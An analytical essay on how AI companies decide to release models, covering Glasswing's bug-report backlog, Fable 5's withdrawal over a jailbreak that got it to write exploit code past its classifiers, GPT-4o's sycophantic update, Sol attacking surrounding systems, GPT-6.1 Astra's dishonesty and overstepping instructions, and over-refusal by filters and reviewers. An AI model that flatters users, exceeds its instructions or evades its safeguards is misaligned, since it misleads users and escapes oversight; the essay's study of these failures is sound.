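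Outsiders can see more of the open-source work because Anthropic publishes a running count. Alan Coopersmith, a software engineer, copied the first version to a security mailing list in May, and Anthropic (2026) last updated the count on 2 November.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
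| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures include discoveries by other Claude models, so they cannot show what Mythos Preview achieved alone.

Candidate flaws start out unconfirmed, and human work limits how quickly they can be checked, reported and patched. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates by November and confirmed 94.2% as real. Someone then has to write a report, and a maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, has to read it, fix the code and publish the new version. In May, serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

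Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, considers the results a failure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, compared with 629 in the running count. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the ledger reveals most details of a flaw only after its secrecy period ends. Even the higher figure is under 2% of all candidates. Garrity also found that just two of the 442 catalogued flaws he could trace to Anthropic had been used in real attacks, and took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger.

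That last inference is weak. Anthropic told maintainers about these flaws privately, so a successful defence would have kept the number of attacks low. The low number is therefore little evidence of what criminals would have done with the model.

Garrity also misreads the 1,654 findings marked as duplicates as flaws that somebody else found and fixed while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another Anthropic finding. Garrity's doubts about the 94.2% rate are better founded, because it counts duplicates as correct, along with real bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix.

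A maintainer's experience can differ greatly from that average. Daniel Stenberg, who runs curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that of the 34 Stenberg had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. VulnCheck links these reports to a scanning service that Anthropic launched in October and that leaves maintainers to check the results themselves. One project is a small sample, but it shows that the work of checking falls on maintainers when a company sends out findings faster than anyone can verify them.

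In the May update, repairs depended more on who controlled the code than on which model found the flaws. Businesses had used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to the businesses repairing their own code. In the open-source projects, where a stronger model did the searching, maintainers had patched 97.

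Neither the May update nor Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reports an attack by a partner. The known failure of access control, when outsiders got in through a contractor in April, involved no attacks. Separately, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* cites a Financial Times report that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to carry out cyberattacks. If so, at least one approved user was using it for more than defence, which raises the question of what counts as misuse.

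Anthropic could have learned some of this without giving outsiders access to the model. It knew about the hacking ability from its own tests, and it could have scanned open-source code itself and found that its bug reports overloaded the maintainers. It needed partners to learn how the model performed on large private codebases and whether companies can fix their own code as fast as the model finds flaws. It also needed them to discover a gap in its access restrictions.

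The June announcement extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, all of which first had to meet security requirements. Anthropic has since replaced invitations with applications. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current version as open to vetted security teams and life scientists, with records kept for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. After eight months, many more users have access, but Anthropic has never made the model generally available without its public filters.

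### Fable 5's three days on sale

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a general release of Mythos-level abilities would need highly robust safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model with those abilities, to everyone. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before launch, so the work was well advanced when it made the first statement. Even so, Anthropic went from describing its safeguards as unfinished to describing them as sufficient within a week, which gave outsiders little chance to examine what had changed.

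Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which was available only to Glasswing partners. Fable 5's main extra protection was a set of classifiers, small AI systems that watch each conversation and stop the model from answering dangerous hacking requests. Anthropic set them to block many probably harmless requests too, so that an attacker who got slightly past the boundary would still reach only harmless material. According to Aixploria's *The US Government Just Pulled the Plug on Claude Fable 5*, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the model before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

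Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower one. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June issued its directive, an export control barring foreign nationals wherever they lived. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Anthropic therefore cut off everyone, including American customers and the defenders who were using Mythos 5.

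The directive was separate from the executive order on pre-release review, which President Trump had signed on 2 June. According to the Center for AI Safety, the order divided testing among several security bodies, including the NSA, instead of giving the main role to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It also set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. Unlike the pre-release review, the export control was compulsory.

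The dispute was about how serious Amazon's finding was. Anthropic considered it minor, partly because weaker models on sale could find the same flaws. *GPT-5.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, questioned whether it was a jailbreak at all. The post argues that the researchers "fooled" the model only because the classifiers were refusing legitimate defensive work, and that a better classifier would have allowed the request, leaving nothing to bypass.

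The Center for AI Safety took the government's concern more seriously. It argued that because Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to release to the public without safeguards, the released version could be dangerous too if its safeguards were easy to get around. That reasoning is sound, but it depends on how much of the dangerous ability the jailbreak exposed. According to Anthropic, it exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, also according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. The public cannot check either claim against Amazon's report.

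Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, 19 days after its withdrawal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic in the meantime to align Fable with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

The visible change was a new classifier, which blocks the technique Amazon described in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. In thezvi's view, this is the wrong fix because it blocks more legitimate work, which users then have an incentive to unlock. Anthropic accepted the extra blocking to get the model back on sale and said it would refine the classifier later.

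Anthropic also proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first two. Anthropic has an interest in such a scale because it had just lost 19 days of sales over that technique. Regulators need one too, because officials had no agreed way to tell a minor jailbreak from an emergency.

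Anthropic had predicted at launch that people would find jailbreaks, and it might have found this one itself with one more determined round of testing. Glasswing was unlikely to reveal the weakness because the partners used a model that did not block their requests. Amazon was a partner from the start, so Anthropic could have given Amazon's researchers the filtered model for a few weeks before launch. A limited release prepares a company better for launch when it uses the version the company intends to sell rather than a more permissive one.

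Anthropic could withdraw the model quickly, as OpenAI had done with a flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, but only from all users at once, because a company that doesn't know who its users are can't remove only some of them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide, advises developers to consider whether they need controls to establish nationality. Anthropic reported no attack that used the jailbreak. The documented harm came from the withdrawal, which left people who were using the model to defend software without it for at least two weeks.

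### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the same day the government restored some organisations' access to Mythos 5. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the models' abilities, and at their request it began with the small group of approved partners. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company did not want this arrangement to become the norm, because it keeps good tools from developers, businesses and defenders. OpenAI agreed to it as the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks." The request was officially voluntary, but OpenAI had an obvious reason to accept it while Fable 5 was still offline.

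OpenAI had already tested Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models. Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some components of an attack, but it did not assemble a complete attack by itself, so OpenAI rated it below its Critical threshold. The company had also run automated searches for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100, a powerful AI chip.

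OpenAI used the preview for a more modest purpose, to learn whether honest users could still do their jobs with its filters running. The filters pause a suspicious answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and they sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

Twenty partners are enough to detect a common problem, but probably not a rare one. If the filters seriously disrupted one organisation in seven, the preview would have a better than 95% chance of including at least one of them. If they disrupted one in a hundred, the chance would be about 18%. OpenAI relied on hired experts to test whether criminals could defeat the filters, and their attacks continued during the preview.

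OpenAI described the preview on its first day, before there were any results. It gave no end date beyond "the coming weeks" and did not say what rate of mistaken blocks would be low enough for general release. It promised to use partners' feedback to reduce needless interruptions, but without a target or published before-and-after figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the preview improved the filters or only delayed the launch. A company can easily fix this next time by publishing the rate of mistaken blocks on the first and last days of the preview.

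Only the tests that followed the Hugging Face breach revealed a more serious fault, Sol's tendency to attack surrounding systems. Approved partners doing ordinary work may never have created the conditions in which the model behaves that way.

### What only outside use revealed

In each of these cases, the developer knew about the dangerous ability without customers having to discover it. OpenAI knew that GPT-2 wrote plausible text, Anthropic's staff had watched Mythos Preview break into browsers, and OpenAI had measured how far Sol could get. This supports in-house evaluation, but the cases are a biased sample. Companies restrict a model because of what their tests find, so a danger that the tests missed would more likely surface in a general release.

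Outside use revealed more about the people and institutions around a model. A member of the public found a universal jailbreak where invited participants had found none. Maintainers could not keep up with thousands of reports, and an outsider gained access through a contractor. The US government proved willing to remove a model from the market over a weakness its developer thought trivial. A company could have guessed at each of these, and Anthropic did predict jailbreaks and a backlog of repairs, but no laboratory test would have shown the size of the backlog or what officials would do.

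Much of this evidence required very little access. A week-long demonstration tested the filters, and maintainers needed only bug reports, not the model. The strongest case for a limited release is the partners' work on private code, but that work mainly benefited the partners and taught developers less about the safety of a wider release.

Glasswing's monitors were able to count how many approved users tried something forbidden, but neither of Anthropic's updates from May and June includes that number or the number of false alarms. Either figure would help other companies set limits for their own releases and would reveal little to attackers.

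Companies choose which findings to publish, and launch announcements favour satisfied partners. Anthropic's ledger partly remedies this. For each flaw, the company posts a digital fingerprint, a code computed from the full description, before it can publish the description. Anyone can later check that the two match, so Anthropic cannot change a finding without detection. The ledger made Garrity's criticism possible. But it covers only flaws in open-source software, and fewer than one in five of the candidates. It also omits misuse, jailbreaks and flaws in the partners' own systems.

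Government testers could fill some of these gaps, since they see models before release and do not sell them. But in June, days after the executive order gave the government a larger role in testing, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. The public now has to rely more on the companies that run limited releases for evidence about them.

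## How do release rules affect what safety staff approve?

Evidence from tests and limited releases affects the release decision only after a reviewer reads it and recommends releasing the model or holding it. That reviewer has a job and a reputation to protect, and colleagues rarely treat releasing an unsafe model and holding back a safe one as equally bad mistakes. A release rule changes what the reviewer stands to lose, so it can change the reviewer's findings as well as the final decision.

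### The reviewer's cut-off

A reviewer would get blame *B* for approving a harmful model and blame *C* for refusing a harmless one. If the model has probability *p* of being harmful, the expected blame is *pB* for approving it and (1 − *p*)*C* for refusing it. A reviewer who cares only about avoiding blame approves if *pB* is smaller, which happens when *p* is below *C*/(*B* + *C*).

If a harmful release would end the reviewer's career and a needless refusal would only annoy the sales team, *B* might be 99 and *C* might be 1, which puts the reviewer's cut-off at 1%. The company in the earlier trial example gained 5 from releasing a safe model and lost 100 from releasing a hazardous one, so it should accept a risk of up to 4.8%. Between 1% and 4.8%, the reviewer refuses models that the company should release. At 3%, for example, a release would gain the company 1.85 on average, but approving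 it would raise the reviewer's expected blame from 0.97 to 2.97.

This over-refusal can lose the company most of the value it could have gained from releases. If the models under review have risks spread evenly between 0% and 10%, the company should release 48% of them, but the reviewer approves only 10%, and the company loses 62% of that value.

Only the ratio of *B* to *C* matters, and it can tilt either way.

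| Reviewer's situation | *B* | *C* | Approves if the chance of harm is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears a public scandal | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| Faces blame in proportion to the company's losses | 20 | 1 | 4.8% |
| Works for managers who resent late launches | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| Applies a zero-tolerance rule | Any | 0 | 0% |

Fear of scandal describes a drug regulator better than an AI company, because a regulator loses no sales when it delays a drug. Everyone at an AI company notices a delayed launch, but the harm from a bad release may fall on strangers and be hard to trace. A reviewer who faced the blame in the third row would approve a model with a 15% chance of being hazardous, even though the company's expected loss from releasing it is 10.75.

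Most safety staff presumably also care whether people get hurt, so real reviewers will not follow these cut-offs exactly. The formula shows only the direction in which blame shifts their decisions.

Under zero tolerance, nobody can fault a refusal, so *C* and the cut-off are both zero. No evidence can meet that standard, since even three billion uses without a failure would leave a possible failure rate of one in a billion. Staff also have little reason to design a better test, because no result can change the decision. A company that keeps releasing models under such a rule must be rounding some small risks down to zero or deciding that the rule does not cover them.

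### Pressure to find that a rule does not apply

Many release rules ask staff whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and attach consequences to the answer. Suppose a reviewer tries to minimize expected blame and would get 50 units for missing a real crossing. If a false alarm only means a few months of unnecessary filters, it might bring 1 unit, and the reviewer will report a crossing once its probability exceeds about 2%. If a false alarm would stop the company's main business for a year, it might bring 200 units, and the reviewer will wait until the probability exceeds 80%, even with the same model and test results.

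Holden Karnofsky, who argued for revisable safety commitments, described this pressure from inside Anthropic in February 2026. He had helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy, and then led the rewrite that produced version 3. He is also married to the company's president, so he had professional, family and financial reasons to present the change favorably.

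Karnofsky was concerned about the next thresholds up, for helping to create new biological weapons and for automating AI research. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once a model reached these thresholds. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of that happening within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the protection in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting models so severely that the effect would be much the same.

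Finding that a model had crossed either threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company, and Karnofsky thought the public would have benefited little, because competitors would have carried on. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the abilities in question and that safeguards were on schedule. He did not think this had led the company to make an unreasonable judgement, but he wanted to remove the cause of the pressure.

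This testimony is useful because an employee has little to gain from saying that commercial consequences were affecting his employer's risk assessments. But it also supports the change he had been promoting for a year, and outsiders can't check his view that the judgements stayed reasonable. Earlier in February, while the old policy still applied, Anthropic had ruled on admittedly subjective grounds that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for automating research. The ruling may well have been right, but subjective assessments are the most easily swayed by pressure.

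### The grey zone

Much of the pressure arises because a company may be unable to show either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous, a situation Karnofsky calls the "grey zone". Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, after considerable work, including a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

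The people who designed the first scaling policies imagined that tests would show when a model became dangerous, and that the evidence would be strong enough for a company to raise the alarm and persuade governments to act. Karnofsky now expects companies to face a long period of ambiguous evidence before they can convince anyone else. He fears that a company that paused during this period would seem to be raising a false alarm, and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff.

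A threshold with only two possible findings works badly when the risk is uncertain. Suppose the evidence is compatible with any probability of serious harm from 0.5% to 20%. The company's 4.8% cut-off lies inside that range, so a reviewer cannot tell which side the model is on. If "crossed" means a pause and "not crossed" means work continues as usual, the reviewer has a strong incentive to write "not crossed" even when the accurate answer is "we don't know". A rule can avoid this by setting a separate consequence for uncertain findings, preferably one the company can tolerate.

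### What the old policy achieved

Karnofsky doesn't think firm requirements always distort judgement. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak in the areas it covered. Researchers prioritized the company's misuse filters largely because the policy required robust protection. Inventing the filters was only part of the job. Engineers had to build them into the products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints about harmless requests that the filters blocked, decide which customers to exempt, and make sure partner companies selling the model ran the same filters.

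Many of these people had other priorities and different opinions about what was dangerous. A public goal that leadership supported gave them a reason to cooperate, and the Responsible Scaling Officer could follow decisions across departments. Karnofsky remains unsure whether this one goal deserved so much effort, but he thinks the company would not have reached it without something like the policy.

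Writing a public report on the safeguards also helped. When staff later proposed weakening a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the report's next update. This gave staff a reason to avoid increasing risk but didn't rule out every change.

The policy had a more mixed effect on security. It led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held its models' weights. But Karnofsky worries that the focus on weight theft drew attention away from ordinary security improvements. He concludes that requirements generally work best when they are ambitious but achievable. If staff think a requirement is unreasonable, they may work to satisfy its wording instead of reducing risk.

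### How critics answered Karnofsky

Several critics replied that Anthropic had given up the part of the policy that mattered. One thought the new version was even less safe than the old one, and quoted Karnofsky's description of the pressure as an example of what was wrong. Their worry is understandable, because although removing the pause makes it easier to report a danger honestly, it also means the company no longer has to respond to the report in any particular way.

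Another critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The critic argued that the company would have paused only if its leaders thought pausing was a good idea, since they could otherwise rewrite the policy. If so, reviewers felt pressure from a penalty that management would probably have removed before it took effect. The pressure could still have been real, because it depended on what employees believed at the time.

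A third complaint was that too few people had mentioned that Amodei and, through his marriage, Karnofsky stood to become very rich if Anthropic sold shares to the public. In reply to some of the other criticism, Karnofsky said he had always expected a completely new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what. None of these exchanges shows how often pressure changed a finding, which would be hard to establish even with access to the company's files.

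### The tests before Claude 3.7 Sonnet

A year before Karnofsky's account, Anthropic's staff faced a threshold decision with a launch days away. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as 'Ethical' AI Alternative* (2025) reports that in mid-February 2025, senior safety staff told chief executive Dario Amodei that without the right safeguards, people might be able to use the company's next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to help create bioweapons. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, Amodei was then completing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $60 billion.

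The question was whether the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, one level above those Anthropic used at the time. They were required if a model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make or use such a weapon. If the model needed them, the company would have had to take interim measures until they were ready, such as weakening the model, blocking some answers or not releasing it.

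Anthropic's testers were at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California, and ran tests in a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts while Amodei took part by video. The staff offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours to keep to the release date. Amodei refused, and remembers replying, "If you do that, you will not do a good job." After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

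The safety staff themselves offered to rush, as one would expect if they thought colleagues would blame them for a delay. Amodei could relieve them of that worry because he was the one who would have to answer to investors and customers. Most of this account comes from Amodei, though, and it presents him favourably. A different chief executive could have accepted the offer without breaking an obvious rule, so much can depend on one executive's temperament.

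Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes a formal process in which one team tested the model and wrote a report, and a second team criticised it. The early results were complicated, so the two teams exchanged several rounds of criticism before the Responsible Scaling Officer and Amodei made the final decision. The testers examined six versions of the model and gave decision-makers the highest score that any version had achieved. This made it less likely that poor performance by one version would hide a dangerous ability. The testers did not repeat the trials with human participants on the final version, but checked that its automated test scores fell within the range of earlier versions.

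A sceptic could say that commercial pressure led Anthropic to the conclusion that suited it. But Anthropic also reported that the model had helped participants with some tasks used as proxies for weapons work, and that its next model had a "substantial probability" of needing ASL-3 safeguards. Publishing this forecast made it more awkward to reach the same conclusion about the next model. The episode shows that staff could raise a serious concern days before a launch and get a delay, though it doesn't show whether the rule biased the finding.

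### Safeguards without a finding

In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards although it had not determined that the model needed them. Its policy required these stronger safeguards unless the company could show that a model was far enough below the threshold for needing them. A reviewer who could not tell whether Opus 4 had crossed that threshold could therefore approve the launch with the safeguards, without having to either stop it or call the model safe.

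Early preparation made it easier for Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had started work on these safeguards in anticipation of future models, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not require them. The filters targeted extended help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and were not meant to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. The security measures consisted of more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic could sell the model with these protections and relax them if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

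Under the same policy, Anthropic's staff openly admitted uncertainty when the consequence was filters they had nearly finished, but felt pressure to deny that a model had crossed a threshold when the consequence was a long pause. This fits the arithmetic of false alarms quite well. But this is only one company, and the dangers differed as well as the penalties, so other explanations are possible.

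Pressure can also affect the security requirement instead of the finding about the model. In the month it launched Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Karnofsky recalls that employees disagreed about what the standard meant. Some believed it required protection against skilled staff with authorised access to the weights, which he thought unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thought the company would probably have met even without its new limits on outgoing data. If a company can choose between two readings of a safeguard just before it has to comply, an honest finding about the model's abilities gives outsiders less protection than it seems to.

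In a discussion of the post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one reader accepted that Anthropic had changed an earlier commitment but wondered whether the company had technically broken it, since it was only treating Opus 4 as if it might have reached the threshold. A precautionary label lets a company act before it is certain that a model has reached a threshold, but it also leaves outsiders unsure which of the promises attached to that threshold now apply.

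### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI made the opposite mistake in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, despite reviewers' concerns. Those concerns did not fit any rule that could block a launch. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision.

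Before launch, the update did well on automated tests, and a small group of users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. They did not identify sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and OpenAI had no test for it in the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI tracked problems such as deception mainly to measure general progress.

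OpenAI then had to decide whether to act on the favourable numbers or on a few people's unease. It launched the update, completing the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later called the launch "the wrong call".

Under the cut-off, anyone who wanted to stop this launch would have had to delay a popular update without citing a failed test. That person would certainly have been blamed for a wrong refusal, whereas a wrong approval would have been blamed partly on the favourable results. The rule let a reviewer block a model that helped with weapons, but gave no weight to a reviewer whose only objection was that a model was unpleasant to talk to.

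User trials also measured the wrong thing. Flattery tends to please people in the short term, so a sycophantic model can score above a better one in a trial that counts approval. OpenAI suspected that its training had the same weakness, because it had begun to use ratings from ChatGPT users as one of the training signals. A larger trial of the same kind would have given a more precise estimate of how much users liked the update and made it even harder for the testers to object.

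OpenAI promised to change the rule so that deception, unreliability and personality problems would count as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It also planned to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases run an additional early trial with volunteers.

Seventeen months later OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over similar faults, namely dishonesty and a tendency to exceed its instructions. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model was also better than earlier ones at finishing difficult work by itself, and that OpenAI had planned to release it in October. The company announced the cancellation a day before its annual developer conference, where it had launched models before, so refusing was expensive and very visible.

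Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness but did not quite meet the company's standard for safety and alignment. The decision is consistent with the promises of 2025, but they may not have caused it. By September 2026, OpenAI had also been through the Hugging Face breach, which would have led it to expect more blame for releasing another model that exceeded its instructions.

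### Why David Robinson left OpenAI

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years, thought its launch process was too permissive. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In an essay for the *Atlantic*, he wrote that the company was failing to take the care he thought necessary "as the company sprints from one launch to the next".

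Robinson put most of the blame on culture. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him describing an approach that begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise." He rejected OpenAI's reliance on iterative deployment. He wanted AI companies to draw on safety expertise from other fields, and to develop new scientific methods for checking how models behave when unobserved before building significantly stronger ones.

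OpenAI answered that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down." GPT-6.1 Astra was a recent example. According to Mint, the company also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training.

Both sides can be right, since a company may refuse one clearly unsatisfactory model and still examine the others too quickly. Robinson's criticism matters because he had worked on both the written rules and the reports that applied them, and he thought speed and optimism undermined the care those documents were supposed to ensure. His resignation essay gives only his side, and outsiders can't tell from it whether the company was wrong to approve any of the 12 launches.

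Departures can also change what a company approves without anyone rewriting a rule. If five reviewers have cut-offs of 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 15%, their average is 6%. If the two most cautious reviewers then leave in frustration, the average rises to 9%. Robinson was one of several people to leave OpenAI's safety staff that year, including its safety chief, Johannes Heidecke. But people leave for many reasons, and their replacements may be just as cautious.

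### Measurements from medicine

Medicine offers better data, because regulators and ethics boards make many similar decisions and leave records. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated how strict the US drug regulator's statistical standard should be to minimise total expected harm to patients. They counted the harm from approving useless drugs and from rejecting useful ones. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass a trial.

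The best level depended heavily on the disease. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had few good treatments, it was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times as permissive as the standard. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual standard was too lax. Part of the problem was that regulators applied one level to very different losses. An AI company that used one standard for both a bioweapons risk and an irritating writing style would also be too strict in some cases and too lax in others.

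This calculation doesn't cover the motives of the people who apply the standard, but research on deadlines offers evidence about behaviour. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied the same regulator's deadlines for deciding on drug applications. Decisions piled up just before the deadlines, and drugs approved then later had more safety problems, including withdrawals and severe warnings. A deadline makes it harder to say "not yet", much as a launch date does. This suggests that Amodei was wise to refuse the 72-hour test, and it makes Robinson's account of a company rushing between launches worrying.

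Research ethics boards can reach different decisions under the same rule. In the United States, these boards must approve most studies on people before they begin. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes how one low-risk study went through review at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. The researchers had designed the study to qualify for a quick form of review.

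| Decision on the same study | Clinics |
|---|---|
| No review needed | 1 |
| Quick review | 10 |
| Full review | 31 |
| Rejected as too risky | 1 |

The review process took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months, and most of the changes that boards requested concerned wording. One would expect this if reviewers face blame for approving a harmful study and almost none for wasting a year of a researcher's time. The evidence is limited because an observational study involves little danger, and heavy review may be worthwhile for riskier research. But the boards all worked under the same federal regulations, so differences in the rules cannot explain why one board decided the study needed no review and another considered it too dangerous to permit.

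No published experiment appears to have tested how different release rules change what AI safety reviewers find or recommend, though one would not be hard to design. Researchers could give experienced evaluators the same test results, telling half of them that crossing the threshold would trigger extra filters and the other half that it would trigger a year's pause. Each evaluator would estimate the probability of a crossing before making a recommendation. If the two groups gave different probabilities, the consequence would be distorting their estimates. If only their recommendations differed, it would be affecting only their decisions. The experiment would probably understate the effect because it couldn't reproduce the fear of losing a job or an investment round.

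### Changing the incentives

A company can reduce over-refusal by making refusals visible. It could record each one's estimated risk, the benefits lost, the evidence that would change the decision and a review date. In the first example, *B* was 99 and *C*, the blame for a wrong refusal, was 1. If the record raised *C* to 5, the reviewer's cut-off would rise from 1% to 4.8%, almost exactly where the company wants it. A company can also gather evidence from a model after refusing to release it. OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra for research, so its staff can continue to study the faults that stopped the launch.

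Such records will not quickly show whether a reviewer's cut-off is right. If a company releases ten models a year and each has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, there is a 90% chance that none of them does. If the risk per model is actually 5%, that chance is still 60%. Records are more useful for checking predictions about common events, such as how many jailbreaks people will find in the first month or how many harmless requests a filter will block. A reviewer who is consistently wrong about those may also be wrong about serious harm.

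Pressure on safety staff to change their findings requires a different remedy, which is to separate estimating the risk from deciding whether to release. One team reports how likely harm is and how uncertain that estimate is, while other people weigh the benefits and take responsibility for the release. Anthropic and OpenAI already divide the work roughly this way, but their testers know what a bad result would mean for the launch. A company could require testers to submit their estimates before it sets a release date, and forbid managers from editing those estimates.

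Karnofsky defends Anthropic's new Risk Reports partly by arguing that staff can describe the risk honestly if they are no longer trying to prove that the company has met a standard and can avoid a pause. The drawback is that a frank report may change nothing. A company could limit that problem by requiring the decision-maker to publish a reply to the risk estimate, including the reason for any release that went ahead despite a high estimate.

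If five people split the blame for both kinds of error equally, *B* and *C* both fall by four-fifths and the cut-off stays where it was. To change it, the company has to protect reviewers from one kind of blame more than the other, for example by promising that nobody will be penalized for an approval that followed the agreed procedure and honestly reported the evidence. The promise has to cover objections too, or it would not protect testers like those who felt uneasy about GPT-4o.

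The voting rule also affects which models are approved. Suppose three reviewers each misjudge a model 20% of the time, independently of one another. If any one of them can block a release, they will refuse 49% of safe models and approve fewer than 1% of hazardous ones. If all three must object to block it, they will refuse fewer than 1% of safe models and approve 49% of hazardous ones. A majority vote gets about 10% wrong in each direction. A company that fears irreversible harm might reasonably give every reviewer a veto over publishing a model's weights and use a majority vote for a limited release that it can end. These percentages assume independent errors, but in practice reviewers who read the same report and work for the same boss will often make the same mistake.

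Outside reviewers can break that pattern because their salaries don't depend on the launch. Karnofsky thinks outside review could be very valuable but says that Anthropic has almost no experience with it. Reviewers would need access to highly sensitive information, and a company would struggle to answer an unreasonable verdict in public without revealing secrets. Impartial reviewers are also hard to find. Many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations, and some could become major donors to the non-profit groups best qualified to do the work. He thinks government agencies are unlikely to want to comment publicly on a particular company's practices.

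Reviewers who are independent of the company still fear blame. The drug regulator and the ethics boards are outside reviewers, and their incentives favour refusal because delay does them little harm. A reviewer whom the company pays and can replace may favour approval. An outside body would have reason to avoid both mistaken refusals and mistaken approvals if someone other than the company chose it and it had to publish how long its reviews took, what was lost because of its refusals and which of its approvals went wrong.

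## When does a flat ban work better than a risk limit?

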